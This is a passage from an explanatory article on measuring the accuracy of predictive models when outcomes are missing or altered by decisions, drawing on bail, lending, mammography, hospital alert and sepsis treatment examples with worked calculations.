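| Relative at the hearing | 700 | 70 | Release |
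| No relative at the hearing | 300 | 150 | Jail |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | |

Of the 700 released defendants, 70 miss court, which is the 10% the model predicted. But if the court relied on the model instead and released all 1,000 defendants, 220 of them (22%) would miss court. The model looks accurate on released defendants only because the judge has already detained the riskier ones.

More data of the same kind would not expose the error, since the rate among released defendants would still be 10% even with a million of them. Let Y = 1 if a person would miss court, X be the recorded facts, and D = 1 if the judge releases the person. The test measures P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), but the court needs P(Y = 1 | X). These are equal if, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision is unrelated to whether they would miss court. Here it is related because the relative's presence is an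 unmeasured confounder, which influences the judge and also predicts the outcome.

The model can also overstate the risk. If the judge had jailed the 300 out of prejudice, and only 15 of them would have missed court, the true rate would be 8.5%. The court's records would look the same in both situations.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have long dealt with a related problem called verification bias, which distorts a test's measured accuracy when doctors verify the diagnosis mainly for patients with one test result. For example, doctors often do a biopsy after a suspicious scan but rarely after a clear one.

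A doctor could in principle find out whether an unchecked patient has the disease, but nobody can find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The data also tend to be missing for different reasons. In the standard case of verification bias, the recorded test result determines who gets checked, whereas a judge's decision may depend on things that nobody wrote down.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. The invented AI that flagged 170 of 1,000 clinic visits can show how it works. Its true sensitivity was 80% and its true specificity 90%. Suppose a panel checks every flagged visit but only a random tenth of the others.

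| | Visits | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raised a flag | 170 | 170 | 80 | 80 |
| AI raised no flag | 830 | 83 | 2 | 20 |

An analyst who uses only the checked visits gets a sensitivity of 80 / 82, or 98%. The specificity comes out at 47%, because only 81 of the 171 checked visits that were sound had no flag. Both figures are badly wrong. The correction instead takes the error rate among the checked visits in each row and applies it to the whole row:

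sensitivity = P(flag) × P(error | flag, checked) / [P(flag) × P(error | flag, checked) + P(no flag) × P(error | no flag, checked)]

The 2 errors in 83 unflagged visits imply about 20 in all 830. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 80 / 100, or 80%, the estimated specificity is 810 / 900, or 90%, and both estimates are correct.

The correction assumes that, within each row, the panel's choice of visits had nothing to do with whether they contained an error. If colleagues had sent the panel the 83 unflagged visits that worried them most, it might have found 10 errors. The correction would scale these up to 100, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 44%. Chance also matters a lot when the checked sample is small. If a random sample happened to contain 4 errors instead of 2, the estimate would be 67%.

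Analysts can make the same assumption about bail or loans, for example that released and jailed defendants with the same recorded facts are equally risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that the assumption gives an exact answer if every type of person also has some chance of a recorded outcome. However, the assumption is false in the example with the relatives. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) raises this objection for models that predict neurological recovery. Whether anyone observes a patient's recovery can depend on the medical judgement that the model is meant to support, and perhaps on bedside signs missing from the data.

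### How often were the mammography alerts right?

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing outcomes can still calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest values the answer could take. The safety-net alerts in the German mammography study suit this method because doctors investigated only some of the women concerned. Eisemann and colleagues give the following counts.

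| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed after an accepted alert | 204 |

If we count only the 541 recalled women as verified, the alert's positive predictive value among verified women was 38% (204 / 541). The 1,692 unverified women consist of 1,156 whose radiologist rejected the alert and 536 whom the consensus conference decided not to recall. Across all 2,233 women, the alert's positive predictive value could be anywhere from 9% (204 / 2,233), if none of the unverified women had cancer, to 85% (1,896 / 2,233), if all of them did.

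In general, if n is the number of alerts, v the number verified and c the number confirmed as correct, then

c / n ≤ positive predictive value ≤ (c + n − v) / n

The distance between the two limits is the share of alerts that nobody verified, (n − v) / n, which is 76% here. A larger study would not narrow this distance unless doctors verified a larger share of the alerts, but making assumptions would.

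| Assumption about the unverified women | Possible predictive value |
|---|---|
| None | 9% to 85% |
| The consensus conferences missed no cancers | 9% to 61% |
| Unverified women had cancer no more often than recalled women | 9% to 38% |
| The conferences missed no cancers, and women with rejected alerts had cancer no more often than women with accepted ones | 9% to 19% |

The upper limit of 85% is medically implausible because it would require 1,692 undetected cancers in a study where radiologists found 2,881 among 461,818 women. The assumption behind the 38% limit is mild, since it would fail only if the doctors had chosen whom to recall less accurately than chance. The true value is therefore probably well below 38%, and the figure for verified women is best read as an upper limit. The 19% limit depends on the conferences having made no mistakes, which is harder to believe.

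The lower limit of 9% may be too low. The published table includes recalls and cancers only after accepted alerts, but a woman whose radiologist rejected the alert could still be recalled if the other radiologist found the images suspicious. If doctors found cancer in some of the women with rejected alerts, the lower limit would be above 9%.

These figures also describe only the alerts that radiologists saw. The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, but radiologists saw no alert for 1,726 of them, presumably often because they had already found the images suspicious. The AI's highly suspicious ratings as a whole were therefore probably right more often than the alerts were.

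Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up, but no results appear to have been published yet. Such follow-up is meant to find interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The paper reports on MASAI, the randomised trial of a different AI procedure. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

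Follow-up reveals many of the missing outcomes, but it is an imperfect check on whether an alert was correct. A cancer diagnosed 18 months after a screening may not have been visible at the time, and a slow-growing cancer that was visible may still be undiagnosed two years later.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But a strict judge may jail someone whom a more lenient colleague would have released, and the colleague's records contain outcomes for similar people. Researchers can use these outcomes only when courts assign cases to judges quasi-randomly, for instance by a rota unrelated to the case, so that each judge sees about the same mix of defendants.

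#### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses a lenient judge's records to compare a model with a strict judge. Suppose two judges in the same court have these records.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Released and missed court | 135 | 84 |

The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have a known outcome.
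2. Rank them by the risk that the model predicts.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, so that 700 remain, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of those 700 missed court.

If the answer is 60, the failure rate is 6.0% of the caseload, compared with 8.4% for the strict judge. The model would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, and fewer of those released would have missed court.

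The method doesn't have to guess any outcomes because it keeps everyone the lenient judge jailed in jail and only adds to them. For the same reason, it doesn't quite test the model alone. On its own, the model might release 30 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed and jail 30 others instead. If 5 of those 30 others missed court and all 30 of the newly released people would have, the model's total would rise from 60 to 85, one more than the strict judge's. Contraction is therefore most reliable when the model and the lenient judge largely agree about whom to jail.

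An analyst also can't use this method to evaluate a policy of releasing 95% of defendants, because no judge in these records released more than 90%. The estimate will be noisy if the most lenient judge heard few cases. And if the court sends violent cases to its stricter judges, their caseloads are not comparable to the most lenient judge's.

*The Selective Labels Problem* tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. According to Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, this work and a related bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. That result leaves open whether an algorithm would outperform the best judges. Chen, Li and Mao also cite a study that extends the approach to immigration detention.

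#### Estimating the risk of everyone

Contraction compares policies, but researchers often want to know the risk of the whole population, including the people whom every judge would jail. The judge's identity can then serve as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. The lenient judge released 200 more people than the strict one, and 51 more people missed court. Dividing the two gives

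(0.135 − 0.084) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 25.5%

If the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict one would, 25.5% is the failure rate among the 200 borderline defendants on whom they differ. It is tempting to apply the rate to all defendants. Chen and colleagues prove when this is legitimate. With Z for the judge, their general formula is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges it reduces to the division above. The formula is correct only if the unrecorded things that make one judge more willing than another to release somebody are unrelated to that person's risk.

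That condition is unlikely to hold in a courtroom, where both judges will release the obviously safe defendants and disagree about the riskier ones. It can't hold in this example. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 135 missed court, and at most another 100 would have if released. The overall rate must therefore be between 13.5% and 23.5%, so it can't be 25.5%.

Chen and colleagues say the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong, and they derive bounds for when those assumptions fail. They also train classifiers to perform well across the whole range within those bounds. In their numerical experiments, these classifiers outperformed the alternatives.

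Another approach is to look for a trend across judges and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Of the people the strict judge released, 12% missed court, compared with 15% for the lenient judge. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 16.5% for the imaginary judge, which is within the bounds. Two judges are too few to check whether the line is straight. The method also assumes that the judges are equally good at spotting risk. If the lenient judge is worse at this, the increase from 12% to 15% partly reflects bad choices, and the line will be too steep.

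*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the quasi-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. The paper studies algorithmic discrimination, in which an algorithm treats white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently because their data differ systematically. The corrected algorithms eliminated this discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately. The correction could improve both fairness and accuracy, rather than trading one for the other, because conventional algorithms learn only from released defendants and so start out with avoidable errors.

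### Adding knowledge from outside the records

Many settings have no quasi-random assignment to exploit. There may also be people whom nobody would release. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. No labelled cases resemble these people, so weighting doesn't help, because it works by making similar labelled cases count for more.

#### Trusting experts when they agree

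De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest treating the experts as correct wherever they nearly always make the same decision. An analyst trains a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the model gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal its outcome, the analyst fills in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. Weighting can then handle the remaining cases, where the experts' decisions varied.

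They tried this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data show whether a child was placed outside the home in the next two years only if workers investigated. Filling in outcomes did not change overall performance. Workers would almost certainly have screened out only a few of the reports, and a model trained only on investigated reports already rated those as fairly low risk.

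The researchers then altered the data so that far more reports were predictably screened out, and none of those children would have been placed outside the home. A model trained only on investigated reports now did poorly on the others. Testing it on investigated reports alone did not reveal the problem, but a test that included the filled-in outcomes did. This shows that a standard test can miss a serious failure. It does not show that call workers are right when they agree, because the researchers altered the data to make them right.

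If experts share a prejudice or a mistaken belief, the method will copy it into the data as fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the method does not correct for unrecorded information in cases where experts disagree. The judge who noticed the relatives, for example, would still cause the same error.

#### Known disease rates

Health researchers often know how common a disease is, even if they don't know who has it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used this to estimate breast cancer risk for 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. If the untested women could have any rate of cancer, the rate for all the women could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. The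 researchers set it at 2%, based on national statistics. Writing u for the rate among untested women,

0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × u = 2%

which gives u ≈ 1%. The untested women had about a third of the tested women's risk.

This constraint fixes only the average, so estimating how risk varies among the untested women requires assumptions about how recorded and unrecorded factors combine. The model also uses an expertise constraint, which assumes that certain recorded features affect who gets tested only through their effect on risk. For example, two women with the same cancer risk should be equally likely to have a mammogram even if one is taller. The researchers did not apply this constraint to age, genetic risk, or racial and socioeconomic features, which could plausibly affect testing in other ways.

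Without the known disease rate, the model's estimates of cancer risk first rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. With the known rate as a constraint, the estimates followed a more plausible age trend.

The researchers could partly check the model's predictions for untested women, because some of them came to a later visit. Of those the model placed in the highest-risk fifth, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the lowest-risk fifth. Among tested women, the figures were 6.0% and 1.8%. The check is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

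The result is sensitive to the outside figure. If the true rate for these women were 2.5% instead of 2%, the rate among untested women would be about 2%, double the first estimate. National statistics could be off by that much for volunteers in a health database. Balachandar and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the disease rate, but the more uncertain the rate is, the less it narrows the range.

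### When a range is enough

Bounds can be useful because many practical questions only require comparing two options, and it can be clear which is better even if neither option's accuracy is known.

In the Wisconsin bail study, for example, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges' decisions with what the algorithm would have recommended in the 943 hearings where judges did not see its recommendation.

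| | Algorithm: release | Algorithm: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the 284 disagreements affect the comparison. In 195 of these, the judge released the person and the outcome is on record. The other 89 are unknown. Let f be the number of the 195 who misbehaved after release. On those cases the judge made f mistakes and the algorithm 195 − f. Now assume the best for the algorithm, that all 89 people would have behaved well without cash bail. The judge then made 89 more mistakes and the algorithm none. The algorithm's extra mistakes come to

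(195 − f) − (f + 89) = 106 − 2f

If f is below 53, the algorithm made more mistakes than the judge, whatever the 89 would have done.

In their full analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the hearings in which judges saw the recommendation, and allowed for chance. They found that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail more often on people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judges when tested as a replacement for them. The draft dates from October 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current language models.

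The comparison worked because the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge. If it had mostly recommended releasing people from whom the judge demanded bail, nearly all the disagreements would have been in the cell where outcomes are unknown. D'Amour's lending company had this problem whenever it wanted to evaluate a more lenient AI.

#### Combining two sets of decisions

A trial with two groups of decisions can narrow the range further. Suppose an AI would approve everyone in a large set of loan applicants, and a lender randomly assigns each applicant to an officer who follows one of two policies.

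| Per 1,000 applicants | Cautious policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 700 |
| Repaid | 580 | 550 |
| Defaulted | 20 | 150 |

Under the permissive policy, 150 of every 1,000 applicants defaulted and 550 repaid, so between 150 and 450 would default. Under the cautious policy, 580 of every 1,000 repaid, so at most 420 would default. Both groups contain the same mix of applicants, so the analyst can combine these limits and conclude that the AI's default rate would be between 15% and 42%.

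D'Amour explains that this is why the bounds from Ben-Michael and colleagues are tighter than those from contraction, which uses only a comparison with the most lenient decision-maker. The analyst can't simply add up the outcomes from both groups, because nobody knows how many of the good borrowers found by one policy would also have been approved by the other.

#### Whether a better algorithm exists

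Regulators may need to answer a harder question, whether any other algorithm would be better than the one in use. Under US employment law, for example, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Liu and colleagues study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of best available compromises between accuracy for each of two groups and equal treatment of the groups. An algorithm is off the frontier if some alternative is at least as good in all these respects and better in at least one.

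With selective labels, an analyst cannot calculate the frontier exactly, but can assume that the current algorithm was right in every case where the outcome is missing. This assumption favours the current algorithm as much as possible, so an alternative that still performs better must do so whatever the true outcomes are.

Suppose the current algorithm and the alternative disagree about 100 people in one group, and outcomes are recorded for 80 of them. The alternative is right about 55 of the 80 and the current algorithm about 25. Even if the current algorithm is right about all of the other 20, it is right about only 45 of the 100, compared with 55 for the alternative. If the alternative is also more accurate in the other group, and doesn't widen the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, the current algorithm is off the frontier.

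Liu and colleagues prove that a single alternative of this kind exists whenever the data rule out that the current algorithm is on the frontier. They also show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy. If no alternative wins under the favourable assumption, we can't tell from the records whether the current algorithm is on the frontier.

The result covers yes-or-no outcomes, counts every mistake equally, and measures fairness only by how often each group gets each decision. It also requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds for every combination of characteristics in the data, which excludes people like New Hampshire's murder defendants. The paper is a theoretical draft from October 2026, and the software and first applications to real data are still in development.

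## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

The court has no outcome for a defendant it jailed. When doctors treat a patient because of an alert, the hospital does have an outcome, but it is the outcome with treatment, while the alert predicted what would happen without it. An analyst can easily count missing outcomes and so knows how large the gap is, but altered outcomes look like any other entry in the data.

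Suppose a model flags 100 patients as at risk of septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it if nobody acted on the alerts. Clinicians treat 80% of the patients who would develop it and 80% of those who would not, and treatment prevents it half the time. Of the 40 patients, 32 are treated and 16 of those avoid septic shock, so the hospital records 24 cases. The model's positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 40% to 24%, although the model has not changed.

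Researchers call this problem "confounding medical interventions". In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) prefer "interfering" to "confounding" because the prediction changes who gets treated and doesn't confound the relationship between treatment and outcome.

The size of the error depends on whom clinicians treat:

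observed predictive value = true predictive value × (1 − t × e)

Among patients who would have the event without treatment, t is the share who are treated, and e is the share of the treated patients' events that treatment prevents. In the table, clinicians treat 50 of the 100 patients, and treatment again prevents half of the events.

| Whom clinicians treat | Treated patients who would have had the event | Events among all 100 | Events among the 50 untreated |
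|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at random | 20 | 30 (30%) | 20 (40%) |
| Mostly patients at real risk | 30 | 25 (25%) | 10 (20%) |
| Mostly patients not at risk | 10 | 35 (35%) | 30 (60%) |

The better clinicians are at picking out the patients who need help, the less accurate the alerts appear. If clinicians ignored every alert, the hospital would measure the correct 40%. A falling predictive value can therefore mean that the model is getting worse or that staff have started to use it well. Measuring only untreated patients gives the correct value if clinicians choose whom to treat at random, but otherwise the result can be too high or too low.

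### Correcting the measured accuracy

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to recover the true figures. Suppose the 100 alerts came from 1,000 patients, and 10 of the 900 patients without an alert also had the event.

| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 1,000 patients | 50 | 34 |
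| Positive predictive value | 40% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Their correction for the positive predictive value is

true predictive value = P(D | alert) − CE / P(alert)

where D is the recorded event and CE is the causal effect of the model on the event rate among all patients. CE is negative when the model prevents events. Here it is −1.6 percentage points, because the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. Alerts went to 10% of patients, so the correction adds 1.6 / 0.10 = 16 points to the observed 24%, which gives 40%. The division is needed because the whole change in the event rate happened among the tenth of patients who had an alert.

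If the model affects care only through its alerts, patients without an alert get the same care they would have had without the model, so the negative predictive value needs no correction. But a clinician might take the lack of an alert as reassurance and withhold a treatment. If this caused 8 extra events among the 900 patients without an alert, the negative predictive value would fall to 98.0%. CE would shrink to −0.8 points, and the corrected positive predictive value would come out at 32% instead of 40%.

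#### Estimating the model's effect

A hospital can't observe what its event rate would have been without the model. It could use the rate from before the model arrived, but this works only if nothing else has changed, such as the mix of patients or the standard of care. Ansari and colleagues instead calculate CE from the effect of the treatment:

CE = (effect of treatment × share of patients treated) after deployment − (effect of treatment × share of patients treated) before deployment

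The effect of treatment is the average change in risk among patients who receive it. If nobody in the example received this treatment before clinicians began using the model, the second product is zero. Afterwards, clinicians treated 80 of 1,000 patients and prevented 16 events, so treatment lowered the treated patients' risk by an average of 20 percentage points. Multiplying −20 points by the 8% of patients treated gives −1.6 points.

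The researchers first showed how large the problem can be by altering patient outcomes in data for a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the event higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The measured AUROC fell from its true value of 0.86 to as low as 0.24 as the simulated clinicians treated more of the flagged patients and treatment worked better. It can fall below 0.5 because successful treatment prevents events the model predicted and leaves the ones it missed.

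They then tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four simulated settings, including one in which another new test also led clinicians to treat more patients.

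These simulations don't test the assumption most likely to fail, which is that the estimate of the treatment's effect has no unmeasured confounding. The simulated clinicians used only information in the data, so the results mainly confirm that the formulas work when the assumption holds. Real clinicians may treat patients who look sicker than their records suggest. Treated patients then do worse than expected from their records, and the treatment looks less effective than it is. If the hospital in the example estimated a 10-point reduction in risk instead of 20, the correction would give 32%. If it found no effect, the correction would leave the misleading 24% unchanged.

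Ansari and colleagues derive the size of this error. If the treatment estimate is wrong by the same amount b before and after deployment, the predictive value is wrong by

b × (increase in share treated) / P(alert)

The error would disappear if the model could not increase the number of treatments, for example because intensive care is always full. But the model would still change who gets a bed, and b may well differ between the patients clinicians used to choose and those they choose now.

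The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient. Many hospital models update their scores every few hours, so they would need an extension that does not exist yet.

### Noticing when a model gets worse

A hospital may not need to know a model's exact accuracy if it can tell when the accuracy has dropped. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that data from untreated patients can be enough to detect a drop, even when those patients are not typical.

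Their method compares patients with the same predicted risk over time. It keeps a running total of the differences between expected and actual outcomes, and raises an alarm when the total is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The method is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, whether they are treated is unrelated to how they would have done untreated. The second allows clinicians to use unrecorded information, as long as it always biases the results by the same amount.

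For example, suppose a group of patients has a predicted risk of 30%, but only 20% of the untreated ones have the event because clinicians treat the sicker ones. If that rate later rises to 28% and clinicians still choose whom to treat in the same way, the risk of the whole group has also risen by 8 points. Both rates understate the group's true risk, but by the same amount, so the bias cancels out when they are subtracted.

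Heavy reliance on a model can hide its decline. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when clinicians trusted the model less, because few of these patients remained untreated. When accuracy changed just as much for low-risk patients, trust made little difference to when the alarm came.

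The method can also miss a decline in the model's accuracy if clinicians respond to it. When the researchers simulated clinicians who began to rely more on their own unrecorded observations at the moment accuracy fell, the chance of detecting the fall dropped by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to notice the problem at once, but a slower version of the same response seems natural.

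The researchers tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May. The alarm alone can't show whether the cause was new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic or the effects of Covid itself.

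#### Choosing what to monitor

The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Clinicians can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. Each procedure pairs one of three tests with data from either ordinary care or a trial that assigns follow-up at random. One test checks predictive values for all patients, another checks them within subgroups, and the third checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any subgroup.

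In simulations, a simple procedure that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for everyone, but only because the observed predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started using the model. In other simulations, it was among the slowest. The test for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the procedures that accounted for follow-up, though its result is harder to interpret than a predictive value.

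Random assignment sped up detection only in some settings. Without randomization, all three tests assume no unmeasured confounding. The two tests of predictive values also require every type of patient to have some chance of each option. This requirement is less likely to hold as the model improves, because clinicians follow a better model more consistently.

The observed negative predictive value was too high in these simulations. This seems to conflict with the finding that it needs no correction, but the two papers define it differently. Feng and colleagues calculate a separate value for each treatment option, and the patients whom clinicians send home without follow-up are healthier than average. Ansari and colleagues calculate one value for all patients without an alert, whatever treatment they get. They also note that the monitoring procedures can detect a change but do not estimate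 its size.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Acting on a prediction can also cause the predicted event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-negating predictions, such as a readmission score that leads to follow-up that prevents the readmission, from self-fulfilling ones. A bank may charge a borrower more because a model predicts default, and the higher payments may then cause the default. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

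Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients, of whom 40 would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 50 of them, including 20 who would have died anyway, and all 50 die. The other 50 receive full treatment, and 20 of them die. The model now appears to be right 70% of the time instead of 40%, because 30 people died who would have lived with full treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about how models that look accurate can cause this kind of harm.

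The correction by Ansari and colleagues works here too in principle, with a positive CE. In practice, the hospital would need to know how many patients would have survived if treatment had continued. This is hard to estimate because doctors withdraw treatment mainly from patients they believe will die, often for reasons that are not in the data.

Both effects can occur in the same hospital. If acting on 100 alerts prevents ten events and causes ten others, the predictive value stays at 40%. A stable predictive value therefore does not prove that acting on the alerts had no effect on patients' outcomes.

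#### When the alert creates the diagnosis

Sometimes acting on a prediction changes what the hospital records without changing the patient's health. Feng and colleagues list "circular definitions" as a potential source of bias for the readmission model. If a patient comes to the emergency department with an unclear problem, staff may be more likely to admit someone the model had rated as high-risk, and the prediction then counts as correct.

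A diagnosis of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can also depend on what clinicians do. Researchers often have to identify sepsis from hospital records. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) counts patients as not having sepsis if they received no antibiotics or nobody took a sample to test for infection. This rule is reasonable for searching old records, but if a hospital used it to judge a sepsis alert, a false alarm could lead a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood test, which would help make the patient count as a sepsis case.

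### Did patients do better because clinicians agreed with the AI?

Even if patients do best when the clinician's decision matches the AI's, the AI may still be wrong. A well-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. The system learned from 17,083 admissions at one US teaching hospital, and the researchers tested it on records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere.

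The 2018 paper reports that patients received a vasopressor dose very close to the AI's suggestion 58% of the time, and a similar amount of fluid 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among these patients, and it rose as the actual dose moved further from the suggested one in either direction. The researchers presented this as further validation of the model and called for clinical trials.

None of the clinicians had seen the AI's suggestions, so the matches were coincidental. Some later accounts obscure this. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* says mortality was lower when prescribers "followed" the AI's suggestions. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar pattern with another model and said it suggested that acting on the model's advice could improve survival.

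Better doses would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how ill the patients were. In the invented figures below, the dose has no effect on anyone's survival.

| | Dose matched the AI | Deaths | Dose differed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 routine patients | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| 1,000 very ill patients | 300 | 120 (40%) | 700 | 280 (40%) |
| All patients | 1,100 | 200 (18%) | 900 | 300 (33%) |

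Mortality is 15 points lower among patients whose dose matched, but only because matches were more common for routine patients. There is reason to expect the same pattern with the AI Clinician. Its developers limited it to doses that clinicians gave fairly often in similar situations, so it could not suggest a rare treatment that an unusual patient might need. Patients on very high doses of vasopressors also tend to be extremely ill, and a high dose can differ from the suggested dose by much more than a low dose can.

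The same pattern would appear with a tool in live use if clinicians accepted its advice mainly in straightforward cases, even if the advice was worthless.

#### The dispute over the evaluation

The main evidence for the AI Clinician came from a more elaborate calculation that also relied on agreement between the AI's choices and the treatment patients actually received. The system was built with reinforcement learning, which produces a policy, or rule for choosing a treatment in each situation. The researchers used importance sampling to estimate how well patients would do under the AI's policy. This method gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the AI's choices and almost none to those treated very differently. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the clinicians' policy scored 56.9 and the AI's scored 84.5.

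Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that this keeps the hardest cases from counting against the AI. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians but hardly affects the AI's score if the AI would have chosen a different treatment. They also noticed that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models the original researchers built.

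Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the calculation keeps only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that this could not explain the AI's score, since the AI recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the AI had simply learned to withhold treatment. But it doesn't show that the patients who counted most towards the AI's score were as sick as the rest, and the no-drug result shows that the score can be badly misleading when they are not.

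The critics' experiment was weaker than their argument. They built a different model, used only 5,366 patients who had all received both kinds of treatment, and gave only one patient as an example of the AI's poor advice. The reply rightly rejected this as a test of the original system. It also conceded that "little inference can be drawn" where the AI and clinicians differ, and said the system was far from ready for clinical use.

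Complete agreement becomes rare when treatment involves many decisions. The average patient in the AI Clinician data had about 14 four-hour periods. If a clinician and an AI had an even chance of agreeing in each, they would agree in all 14 for only one patient in 16,384. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluates a dosing model for a sedative in 2,531 patients. Because agreement was rare, those patients provided only as much information after weighting as three equally weighted ones. The paper says this is too few to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

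More data would help with that problem but not with unrecorded differences between patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that such models assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and gives clinicians' unrecorded overall impression of a patient as an example. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026), in *Precision medicine in sepsis*, conclude that lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations does not show that following those recommendations improves outcomes. They want randomised comparisons of any AI treatment recommendation.

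### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Analysts often have to guess whether people's responses to a model are changing the outcomes it predicts. Comparing patients who had an alert with those who did not can't settle this, because the model does not flag patients at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions to people at random and comparing their outcomes. Any difference too large to be explained by chance must then come from the predictions. The test needs no trained model, so analysts can run it before deploying one.

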